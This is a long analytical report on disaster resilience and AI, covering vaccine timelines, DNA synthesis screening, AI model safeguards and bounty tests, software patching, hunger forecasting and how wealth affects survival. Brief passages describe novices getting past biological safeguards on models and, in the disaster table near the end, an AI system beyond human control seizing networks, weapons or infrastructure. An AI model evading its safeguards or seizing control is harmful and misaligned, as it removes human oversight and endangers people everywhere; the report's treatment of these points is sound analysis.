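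Gandhi and colleagues assessed Australia's resilience and found several gaps. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity standards in 2024. The researchers did not try to give Australia an overall score, and they found the results hard to interpret because they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable results for other countries. Some of the evidence was thin. For example, a B− grade for the country's emergency health plan appears to have come from the AI model Claude.

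COVID-19 is a reason for caution about such measurements. Many of the figures for Australia come from the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 rated the United States the best-prepared country and Britain the second-best. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues still found in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, after adjusting for age and under-reporting. But the United States did much worse than its score suggested. It is easier to count laboratories and written plans than to predict whether leaders will act on those plans or the public will cooperate.

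Simons and colleagues have adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents and tried it on Microsoft, using its public documents. A widely used product can make society more vulnerable, because its failure can disrupt many organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, costing more than a billion Australian dollars. Companies can reduce this danger by giving customers tools to detect failures and by advising against use in critical services. Public documents can show whether a company offers such protections, but a better test of whether they work would be a drill in which hospitals or power companies go without the product for a day.

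## Whether AI tools can solve the problems AI creates

The abilities that could make AI dangerous would also help people prevent or contain a disaster. A model that can work out why a virology experiment failed is useful to a vaccine developer, and a model that finds flaws in a power company's software can help the company fix them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat. AI companies are acting on similar ideas. OpenAI, for example, sponsors vetted developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness, according to Hindustan Times.

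Defenders have some advantages. Governments and large companies have far more money than a lone attacker and can recruit experts openly and run large trials. AI companies can also give them more capable models, or the same models with fewer restrictions. The bioengineer who wrote in War on the Rocks expects AI biology tools to deliver cures before they cause harm.

But working within the law also takes time. A vaccine developer has to show that a product is safe and persuade a regulator, while an attacker doesn't have to do either. AI therefore helps defenders most when research or analysis is holding them up, and much less when they are waiting for a trial, a factory or a budget.

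### How long a vaccine takes

The first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, received emergency authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. By then countries had recorded more than 65 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

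Designing the vaccines took very little of this time. Moderna settled on its design within two days of the sequence's publication, so an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved it at most two days. Pfizer and BioNTech did not start their main trial until late July, and British regulators authorised their vaccine about 128 days later.

CEPI estimates that developers could cut vaccine development to 250–300 days using existing methods. It has also proposed a 100-day plan, with about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype, eight weeks to test it and one week to approve it. If AI cut the five weeks of adaptation to one, the total would fall from 98 days to 70. If AI eliminated that step entirely, testing and approval would still take 63 days.

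Most of the reduction from 250 days to 100 comes from a change in what regulators require. The 250-day timeline includes a large trial to show that the vaccine prevents disease. Under the 100-day plan, regulators would first authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk once tests showed that it produced an immune response, and evidence of protection would come later. CEPI warns that this carries new risks, which regulators would need to examine before a pandemic. The plan also depends on having prototype vaccines ready for related viruses.

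| Stage | What AI might speed up | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spotting unusual patterns in health data | Whether anyone collects and tests samples |
| Identification | Comparing a new virus with known ones | Laboratories that can sequence it |
| Vaccine design | Choosing and improving candidates | Earlier research on related viruses |
| Trials | Finding volunteers and checking data | The immune system, the spread of infection and regulators |
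| Manufacture | Planning production | Factories, raw materials and safety checks |
| Delivery | Planning routes and stocks | Money, health workers and public trust |

### What AI has sped up so far

Researchers have published few measurements of how many days AI saves at each stage. For detection, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes new ways to look for genetic traces of disease in wastewater and a "Biothreats Radar" that provides real-time data on biological incidents. These could give earlier warning, but it is unclear how much earlier, or how much AI would add.

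The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If the claim is true, the model could be useful in a remote clinic. But in 2020, scientists published the virus's genetic sequence only 11 days after the World Health Organization learned of the cluster of cases in Wuhan. Noticing an outbreak sooner would probably save more time than identifying the virus faster.

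AI has clearly improved some design work. Protein designs now succeed more often, which might help an attacker but also helps people who develop treatments. AI can also speed up analysis. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that about 2,000 AI agents had analysed data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Scientists had already collected the data, so AI did not shorten the experiments.

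The 326 days already include some help from AI. *Artificial intelligence integration in the drug lifecycle and in regulatory science* reports that Moderna and Pfizer used AI to design trials, find participants, watch for side effects and prepare documents for regulators, but it does not give the time saved. Subtracting AI's full benefit from the COVID-19 timeline would therefore count part of that benefit twice.

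Some claims about how much time AI saves in trials are greatly exaggerated. *The role of artificial intelligence in pandemic responses* cites reports that AI tools cut the time to bring a product to market from ten years to one, with one tool evaluating trial data in less than 24 hours. Such a tool can save only the time people would have spent evaluating the data. CEPI's own study found 37 innovations that sped up the COVID-19 vaccines, including earlier research on related coronaviruses, combined trial phases, and production that began before the results were known.

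AI also cannot make the body respond faster. A full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear. CEPI hopes researchers can find earlier signs in the blood that a vaccine is working, and suggests using computer models to look for signs that predict protection. AI might do this well, but scientists would have to check the signs in people before a pandemic, because regulators would rely on those signs during one.

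Manufacturing depends mostly on preparation. Moderna has opened a vaccine factory at Harwell in England, and CEPI wants a network of factories that can switch to a new vaccine within days. Once doses exist, health services still have to get them to people, and poorer countries may wait longest.

Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that delivering COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days could have saved another 8 million lives, according to Global Cause. That is five times the number of deaths recorded before the first vaccine was authorised, so most of the people who could have been saved died after that date or their deaths were not recorded. Saving them would have required vaccinating many people early, which takes much more than a finished vaccine design.

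### What a month is worth

Speed matters most when an outbreak is growing quickly. Suppose it starts with one case and the number of cases doubles every five days. In 100 days it doubles 20 times:

2^20 = 1,048,576 cases

If health authorities stopped the growth 30 days sooner, the outbreak would double six fewer times. It would be 64 (2^6) times smaller, with about 16,000 cases instead of a million.

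This assumes that nothing slows the spread and that infected people keep meeting others who can catch the disease. Neither assumption can hold for long, because at the same rate there would be more cases than people on Earth by day 165, and people start avoiding each other long before then, as they did in 2020. Authorising a vaccine also does not stop an outbreak immediately.

The COVID-19 death toll grew much more slowly after the first few months. In Healio's *CEPI's moon shot* (2022), CEPI's Melanie Saville put the toll at about 200,000 at 100 days and 1.6 million when the first vaccine was ready. It doubled three times in the 226 days between, or about once every 75 days. At that pace, the toll 30 days earlier would have been about three-quarters as high, instead of 1/64 as high.

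A month gained through earlier detection can therefore be worth far more than a month gained in a vaccine trial. But COVID-19's growth slowed partly because of lockdowns and other disruptive precautions, so an earlier vaccine would also have let people return to normal life sooner. If people could not slow a virus down, every stage of the response would be urgent.

### Safeguards in AI models

AI companies also try to stop people from misusing their models. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. At first they also blocked many ordinary biology questions, but Hindustan Times reports that an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. In September, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists wider access.

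These changes matter for defence because a filter that stops an attacker can also stop someone developing a vaccine. But the 85% figure measures only the inconvenience to legitimate users. It does not show how many dangerous requests still get through, or whether relaxing the filter increased that number.

OpenAI has a $50,000 bounty programme for vetted applicants who try to break its biological safeguards. Such tests can find weaknesses for the company to fix, but they cannot show that none remain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the safeguards on mid-2025 models barely hindered most novices, though newer filters may work better.

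Safeguards on chatbots do not cover the specialised tools that scientists use to design proteins and genomes. The War on the Rocks author notes that developers built these tools with a fraction of the resources behind a leading chatbot, and doubts that stronger safeguards on the leading models would delay biological threats as much as they would delay cyber threats. The team behind the Stanford virus experiment took a different precaution by leaving viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

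Open-weight models are even harder to protect. A company can watch how people use a model on its own servers, improve the filter and close suspicious accounts. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the model. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that China's AI industry is harder to govern through model safeguards because more of it is open.

Suppose filters stopped 90% of the attackers who used closed models. If half of all attackers used equally capable open models without filters, only 45% of attackers would be stopped overall. Closed-model safeguards are therefore most useful during the adaptation buffer, the period before open models catch up. The research organisation RAND says no single safeguard is enough, and recommends combining limits on access with screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

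### Screening DNA orders

Someone still has to turn an open model's design into a physical virus. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders. War on the Rocks calls this the clearest point to intervene, because most other laboratory supplies have so many ordinary uses that an order reveals little. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

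A DNA supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and others do this voluntarily. He wants the government to make it compulsory, because a supplier that skips the checks saves money and may win the order.

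In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and security experts in signing an open letter asking for such a law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The White House issued new DNA screening rules on 5 November, but they apply only to federally funded research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, explains how the rules will work in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

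Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with approved software, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

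The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals unless they take federal money. This is a serious gap for the kind of attack Righetti models, since a lone attacker may have no federal grant to lose. Suppliers might screen everyone instead of running two systems, but the policy does not require it. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers, and members of both parties have introduced bills that could do so.

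*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other concerns from American scientists. The rules apply only in the United States, and they cover new machines for making DNA but not the many already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says screening is only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants the United States and China to discuss screening in their AI talks. Screening by half of the world's suppliers would probably give less than half the benefit of screening by all of them, because customers can choose where to buy. American rules may still have some influence abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, even without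 an international agreement.

Researchers know less about how well screening works than about how many suppliers do it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has sent blind tests to developers of screening software to see whether their tools give consistent results. Under the new policy, NIST will also set standards and have experts try to defeat the systems. NTI notes that this work depends on NIST getting enough funding.

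The tests will also have to keep up with AI. Screening works best when an order resembles a known threat, and Gammack warns that AI can help design sequences that look less familiar. Google DeepMind has shown an early version of a watermark for AI-designed proteins. It could help identify where a design came from, but only if the tool that made the design added a watermark.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

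In October 2026, Britain announced what it calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in support between them. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also contribute. The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

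Hindustan Times reports that one of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. But according to the government, the lab will start by developing ways to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. These would also be useful against a natural pandemic, and open-weight models would not undermine them, because a vaccine works the same way whichever model an attacker used.

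Much of the companies' contribution is credits for using their own models. These can pay for analysis but not for nurses to take samples or volunteers to take part in trials. The government has separately promised £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and about £1 billion for its wider pandemic strategy.

It is too early to judge the lab by results. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that further details of its remit and operations had yet to emerge. One promising part of the plan is to work with Britain's medicines regulator on preparing for health emergencies. Agreeing in advance on what evidence a new vaccine needs might save more time than a faster design tool would.

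### Predicting hunger and paying for food

AI could help prevent some food crises by predicting them. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine information on weather, conflict and other threats to warn governments and aid agencies. An agency can agree in advance to release money when a forecast reaches a set level, so that it doesn't spend weeks discussing what to do after the harvest has failed.

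The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Google's charitable arm funded the project. They give many examples of what AI might do but no measurements of how much hunger it has prevented.

The World Food Programme (WFP) has made a more specific claim. Its data chief, Magan Naidoo, suggested that AI could improve the agency's operational efficiency and the accuracy of its predictions by as much as 30–50%, according to Free Malaysia Today. But WFP's funding fell by about 40% in 2025. Even if AI made every remaining dollar buy 30–50% more aid, the agency could not have made up the loss:

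0.60 × 1.30 = 0.78

0.60 × 1.50 = 0.90

WFP would still have delivered 10–22% less aid than before. This reading of the claim is generous, since much of the budget goes on food and transport, and better predictions do not make food cheaper.

The agency often knows who needs help but cannot afford to provide it. Its funding for food aid in Afghanistan had halved, and Carl Skau, its deputy executive director, said, "We know that people will be dying through this winter." The agency had stopped helping some widows with many children there, and a better forecast would not have changed that.

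Suppose 30 districts need food and an agency can pay for ten. A perfect forecast could save many lives by helping the agency choose the ten in greatest need and deliver the food in time, but the other 20 would still go without. In a war, even food the agency has paid for may not arrive. Skau also said that a WFP contractor had been shot dead in South Sudan that week.

AI may eventually help farmers grow more. Gene banks hold millions of plant samples, but much of their data is in incompatible formats that breeders cannot easily use. AI can help organise these records, recognise useful traits in plants and suggest genetic changes that might help a crop survive heat or disease. The UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development is also testing apps that advise small farmers in Nigeria and Kenya.

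These tools do not shorten growing seasons, and breeders still have to grow a promising plant, test it in different conditions and produce enough seed for farmers to buy. A crop that scientists begin designing now is therefore unlikely to prevent much hunger by 2030. Advice through an app could spread faster, but a farmer who learns that a field needs more fertiliser still has to pay for it. Swanson and colleagues themselves warn in *AI to Fight World Hunger* (2026) that AI could widen the gap between people with and without access to important information.

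### Finding software flaws and fixing them

AI can help defenders most directly in computer security, because they can find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that in October 2026 governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in widely used technology. One was in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web.

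TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that the PHP flaw could have exposed millions of websites, and that several governments took official sites offline while technicians fixed it. Eastern Eye reported no known successful attacks at that point. This is encouraging evidence for the dual-use argument, although attackers do not always reveal their attacks.

Hospitals and power companies may have to leave a software flaw open until they can test the fix and find a safe time to install it. A government can close an information website for a day without much harm, but a hospital cannot easily shut down its patient records system for that long, and a power company cannot cut off a city's electricity to update its software.

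Delays in installing a fix can do harm even when the fix is free. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Better tools for finding flaws would not have helped the hospitals, because the fix was already available and not all of them had installed it.

Hospitals have good reasons to be cautious about software updates. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update shut down systems it was meant to protect. Hospitals may also need the manufacturer's approval before changing the software on medical equipment. Power and water companies use some equipment for decades, and the supplier may no longer produce fixes for it. A small food distributor may have no security staff and may not know which of its programs contain the flaw.

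AI could make this worse by finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. Suppose a hospital needs to install 40 fixes a month and its staff can manage 50. If AI doubles the number of fixes to 80, the hospital will fall behind by 30 a month, or 360 in a year. Attackers can also learn that a flaw exists when its fix is published.

AI can also help with repairs by writing fixes, testing them and working out which are most urgent. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding much more than software releases, which suggests that writing the fix may be the easier part. Organisations that have to test and install the fix do much of the remaining work.

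Britain plans to spend £70 million on a centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million on a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents to strengthen defences. The centre could give hospitals and water companies a long list of vulnerabilities, but its value will depend partly on whether they also get the money and staff to fix them.

Companies can give defenders a head start by limiting who gets a new model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A head start of a few months may be enough for a large software company to fix its products, but it may not be enough for every hospital and water company to install the fixes.

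Software repairs can protect the food supply even if some organisations haven't made them. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw and 99% of them fix it within a month. That leaves 100 exposed, and a criminal who wants a ransom needs only one. But someone who wants to cause mass hunger has to disrupt many power or food companies at once, so each repair makes the attack harder. An epidemic, however, could start from a single successful attack, which is why ChinaTalk warns that DNA screening could work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically.

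## How wealth affects who survives

In a pandemic or a food shortage, people's chances of surviving would depend partly on how much money they had. A rich family can leave a crowded city, pay for private medical care, store months of food or fly abroad while the airports are still open. Money can also buy political priority. During COVID-19, for example, rich countries ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

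People in the same city share a government and often the same hospitals, so differences in their chances of survival come mostly from housing, work, savings and health. Between countries, the wealth of the state also matters, because it pays for hospitals, food reserves and vaccines. In 2021, for example, a poor pensioner in Sweden probably had a better chance of getting an early vaccine than many well-off people in Uganda.

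### COVID-19 deaths within a country

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where researchers can link death records to income. *Individual and neighborhood risk factors of hospital admission and death* (Bell, Hergens and colleagues, 2023) covers about 1.8 million adults in Stockholm from March 2020 to February 2021, excluding people who lived in nursing homes or received care at home. Of these adults, 1,148 died within 30 days of a positive Covid-19 test.

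The table divides them into fifths by household income. The last column adjusts for age, sex, country of birth, education, type of work, household size and earlier illness.

| Household income | Deaths per 100,000 people | Risk compared with the richest fifth, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth | 33 | 1.00 |
| Second richest | 33 | 1.10 |
| Middle | 51 | 1.35 |
| Second poorest | 111 | 1.75 |
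| Poorest fifth | 108 | 2.19 |

Before adjusting for age, health and other factors, the poorest fifth died at about three times the rate of the richest. After adjustment, the poorest still had about twice the risk. Age mattered far more than income, with people aged 75 or over having about 54 times the risk of those under 45.

Income made a much larger difference among people of working age than among pensioners. *A population-based cohort study of socio-demographic risk factors for COVID-19 deaths* (Drefahl, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) covers deaths across Sweden up to early May 2020. Among people aged 20 to 65, the lowest third by income were 5.4 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the highest third. Few people of that age died, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.4.

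Drefahl and colleagues found broadly similar income gaps in deaths from other causes. Poorer Swedes were dying younger before the virus arrived, so some of the COVID-19 gap probably reflects long-standing poor health.

Occupation is another possible explanation, since a bus driver cannot work from home. Billingsley, Brandén and colleagues (2021) tested this on 4.6 million Swedish workers in *COVID-19 mortality across occupations and secondary risks for elderly individuals*. Taxi and bus drivers had more than four times the death risk of skilled workers in IT, economics and administration. Adjusting for income, education and country of birth reduced the ratio to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for occupation barely changed the income gap, and the lowest-paid third still had 2.5 times the risk of the highest-paid third.

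This doesn't rule out an effect of work. Some people have low incomes because they drive taxis, so adjusting for income may hide some of the job's danger. Workers may also have carried the virus home. Older people who lived with someone in an occupation where nobody worked from home had a 73% higher risk than those who lived with someone in an occupation where everybody did.

Poor people could die more often because they are more likely to catch a disease, more likely to die once they have it, or both. A Canadian study of 167,500 people diagnosed with COVID-19, *Association of pre-existing comorbidities with mortality and disease severity*, found that the richest fifth had a 14% lower risk of death than the poorest fifth. That gap is much smaller than Stockholm's. The Stockholm study included people who never caught the virus, so the comparison suggests that much of the benefit of money comes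 from avoiding infection. Differences between the two countries could also explain the smaller gap.

The evidence that comes closest to being causal concerns housing. *Eviction Moratoria Expiration and COVID-19 Infection Risk* cites research in which infection rates rose after US states let their bans on evictions expire. People who lose their homes may have to move in with relatives or into a shelter, where a virus spreads easily. But states that ended the bans may have relaxed other precautions at about the same time.

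Poorer people do not always die at a higher rate. In South Korea, people with low incomes caught COVID-19 more often, but *The Effects of Income Level on Susceptibility to COVID-19 and COVID-19 Morbidity/Mortality* found no difference in deaths by income. The paper suggests that the government's management of the disease may have contributed to this result. If so, good public health care can provide some of the protection that people elsewhere have to buy.

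### COVID-19 deaths between countries

In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues estimate that more than half of the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 occurred in lower-middle-income countries, including about 4.7 million in India. These totals partly reflect how many people live in those countries, which makes comparing countries harder.

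*Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* combines results from 79 countries and finds about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income countries and 133 in lower-middle-income countries. The last two estimates are too uncertain to tell which is higher. Figures for the poorest countries are even less reliable, because only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's Africa region had monthly national death counts.

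Differences in age distort these comparisons. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) calculated the share of infected people who would die in each region if only age, sex and existing illness mattered. The share was 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of the Asia-Pacific region. Poor countries began the pandemic with a large advantage because their people were young, so national death rates understate the harm that weak hospitals did.

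One way around this is to compare people of the same age. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) found that infected adults under 65 were less likely to die in richer places. For older people, income made no clear difference. The comparison covered only a handful of cities and countries, so one unusual place could have affected the result.

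COVID-19 killed relatively few young people, but a future virus might kill people of all ages at similar rates. Poor countries would then lose their main advantage, which comes from having younger populations, and would still have fewer hospital beds and doctors than rich countries.

### Who received vaccines first

The gap between countries was widest for vaccines. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by October 2021, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100 doses per 100 people on average. Lower-middle-income countries had given just over 40, and low-income countries 3.6.

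The researchers modelled the epidemic in 20 poorer countries, which had started vaccinating one to four months after the United States. If these countries had vaccinated at the American rate, they would have prevented between 54% and 94% of their deaths in the year to October 2021, depending on the country. An earlier start with the same number of doses would have prevented between 6% and 50%, with the least benefit where there were few doses.

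In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) modeled 152 countries and estimated that fully sharing the existing doses from the start would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths in low-income countries would have fallen by 39%. Waiting to share doses until rich countries had vaccinated everyone over 40 would have lost most of this benefit, because the virus had already spread widely in poorer countries by then.

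These models separate the effect of vaccines from that of age or general health better than a comparison of death rates does, because they compare each country with itself under a different vaccine supply. But they assume that health services could have delivered the extra doses and that people would have accepted them. Money alone would not have removed all the causes of the gap in vaccine supply and uptake. *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* (Ferranna, 2023) lists weak health systems and vaccine hesitancy among the causes, along with patents, limited factory capacity and governments' decisions to keep doses for their own people.

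### Occupation and famine

A person's risk in a famine also depends on their occupation. In Sen's account of Bengal in 1943, fishermen, transport workers and farm labourers were among the most likely to become destitute, while peasants and share-croppers, who grew rice themselves, fared better. The authorities supplied cheap food to many workers in Calcutta whose jobs mattered to the war, while starving people from the countryside died in the city's streets.

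These figures measure destitution, and deaths may have followed a different pattern because many victims died of diseases such as malaria. But the figures do show that people's income in normal times doesn't fully predict how they will fare in a crisis. A fisherman with a decent living could lose it within weeks if his customers could no longer afford fish.

### How AI could concentrate wealth

AI could make survival more unequal by shifting income from workers to the owners of capital, such as company shares, buildings and computers. People own very unequal amounts of capital because they can save and inherit it without limit, whereas even the most skilled person can do only so much work. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*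 (2026), it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and ownership of AI services is likely to be even more concentrated.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The richest tenth earn 30% of the wages and own 70% of the capital, so they receive 46 (18 from wages and 28 from capital). If AI cut the workers' share to 40, the richest tenth would receive 54 (12 + 42), and everyone else's total would fall from 54 to 46. The economy would then have to grow by about 17% to bring everyone else's total back to 54.

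Growth would not necessarily help everyone. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which an improvement in AI raises total output in proportion to AI's share of spending. If AI accounts for 5% of spending, making it 10% more productive raises output by about 0.5%. Workers whose skills complement AI gain most, but workers AI can replace earn less than before, even though total output rises. Both effects grow as businesses spend more on AI.

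Evidence for this shift is limited. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites 2025 research finding that AI development lowered workers' share of income across European regions. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reviews two other findings. Freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost work and earnings after companies released tools that generate text and images. American firms that invested heavily in AI grew faster, with most of the gains going to larger firms. But those firms also hired more people, which would be unexpected if AI were simply replacing workers.

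Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that much of the measured increase came from housing and from companies raising prices further above their costs. The paper also describes the evidence on jobs lost to AI as mixed. None of these works measures how much AI has already increased wealth inequality, so the size of the effect is less clear than the mechanism.

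Poor countries could fall further behind even if their own firms barely used AI. Many have grown by offering cheaper labour than rich countries. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may remove this advantage and widen the gap between countries. Governments that lost export income would have less to spend on hospitals or emergency food.

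### Whether people would lose their claim to help

People might also lose the power to demand help, as in the theory of gradual disempowerment. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on inequality after AI surpasses humans, describes and then criticises the similar argument that states share wealth partly because they need educated workers, who can demand votes and public services.

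The main objection the essay raises is that people could still vote. A democratic government that kept control of AI could tax the owners, and voters might become less tolerant of large fortunes once nobody needed billionaires to run the economy. The essay describes this outcome as fairly likely. It adds that a very rich society might be able to support everyone by redistributing only a small part of its wealth.

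COVID-19 offers some support for the objection. Rich countries generally vaccinated older people early, even though most had stopped working. Governments had medical reasons to do this, but it shows that people can receive priority without working. Pensioners are also citizens, and many of them vote. People in low-income countries couldn't vote for the governments that had bought most of the vaccines, and they waited much longer.

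### Private shelters

Some very rich people are preparing to survive without public help. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes meeting five wealthy men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires, at a desert resort. They asked him whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change and how long they should plan to survive alone.

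The chief executive of a brokerage, who had nearly finished an underground bunker, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" The men used "the event" to mean any collapse, whether from a virus, a computer attack or something else. One had arranged for a dozen Navy Seals to come to his compound, but money might be worthless after a collapse, and armed guards could choose their own leader. The men considered keeping the food behind locks only they could open, making guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots instead. They rolled their eyes when Rushkoff told them to treat their guards well now.

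Better AI could make the robot option more realistic. An owner with obedient machines would need fewer people, but would still need electricity, spare parts and some way to be sure the machines stayed obedient.

Rushkoff also doubts that the shelters would work. One company sells bunkers for $40,000 to $8.3 million. However, a sealed indoor garden can become contaminated, and its owner may be unable to replace the soil or plants. Private islands rely on ships and aircraft for basic supplies, and solar panels and water filters need servicing. A shelter could therefore protect someone for weeks or months but still fail in a disaster that lasted years.

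His account rests on his own memory of one meeting with five unnamed people, and he is openly hostile to their outlook. It does not show how common such plans are among the rich. The problem with the guards is still real, because an owner who can no longer pay them or call the police has to keep their loyalty in some other way.

### Which disasters money could help with

Wealth is useful as long as others accept it in exchange for food, work or protection, so how much it helps depends on what still works after the disaster.

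| Disaster | What money could buy | Where it would stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Space to isolate, deliveries, good medical care and perhaps an early vaccine | Staff and relatives can bring the virus in, and nobody can buy a treatment that does not exist |
| Food-price crisis | The usual diet, with plenty left for other things | Unrest or export bans could empty the shops |
| Long grid failure | Stored food, fuel, a generator and a flight out in the first days | Payments, deliveries and repairs could stop |
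| AI system beyond human control | Perhaps a remote place to live | The system could control the networks that hold the money, or threaten people everywhere |

Wealth protects people most in a food-price crisis, because food is still for sale. The richer household in the earlier example could keep buying its old diet with 17% of its reduced income. In a pandemic the benefit is smaller but still large, if the Swedish figures are representative.

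After a few weeks without electricity, a well, stored food and helpful neighbours might matter more than money. But people who had moved their families to a place with power would still be much safer, so wealth would help most in the first days, when it could pay for the move.

Wealth might offer no protection against an AI system beyond human control. If the system only disrupted trade and communications, a well-supplied house could help for a while. If it took over weapons or essential infrastructure, ownership would mean little without courts or police to enforce it. A large fortune could even make its owner a target for whoever was trying to take power.

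### Whether wealth makes prevention more likely

People who expect to escape a disaster have less reason to pay to prevent it. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and a rich person would have a 50% chance of dying in it. Preventing the disaster would lower that person's risk of death by one percentage point (2% × 50%). If they believed a shelter would cut their chance of dying in the disaster to 10%, they would expect prevention to lower their risk by only 0.2 points. This is true even if the shelter wouldn't work, because the calculation uses the risk its owner believes they face.

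Rushkoff calls the underlying idea the "insulation equation": whether people can earn enough money to protect themselves from the damage they cause by earning it. His best example is JC Cole, who was developing farms near New York that would shelter investors in a crisis and help restore local food supplies. For $3 million, an investor would get a place in a guarded compound and a stake in a network of local farms. Cole had found no investors. Rushkoff thinks wealthy people would rather prepare on their own than pay for a national food programme, but they may have thought the farms were a bad investment.

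The behaviour of rich countries during COVID-19 is stronger evidence, although it concerns governments rather than wealthy individuals. They kept most of the early vaccines, and some gave their own people boosters while poorer countries waited for first doses. Sharing was not clearly in their own interest. Moore and colleagues estimate that full sharing would have raised deaths in high-income countries by 22% if people there had behaved as they actually did.

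In the model, if rich countries had also kept their precautions for longer, deaths worldwide would have fallen from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, partly because fewer infections would have given the virus fewer chances to mutate. Many highly vaccinated European countries would have benefited too. A rich country could protect itself only partly, and its voters would have had to accept longer restrictions to gain from helping others.

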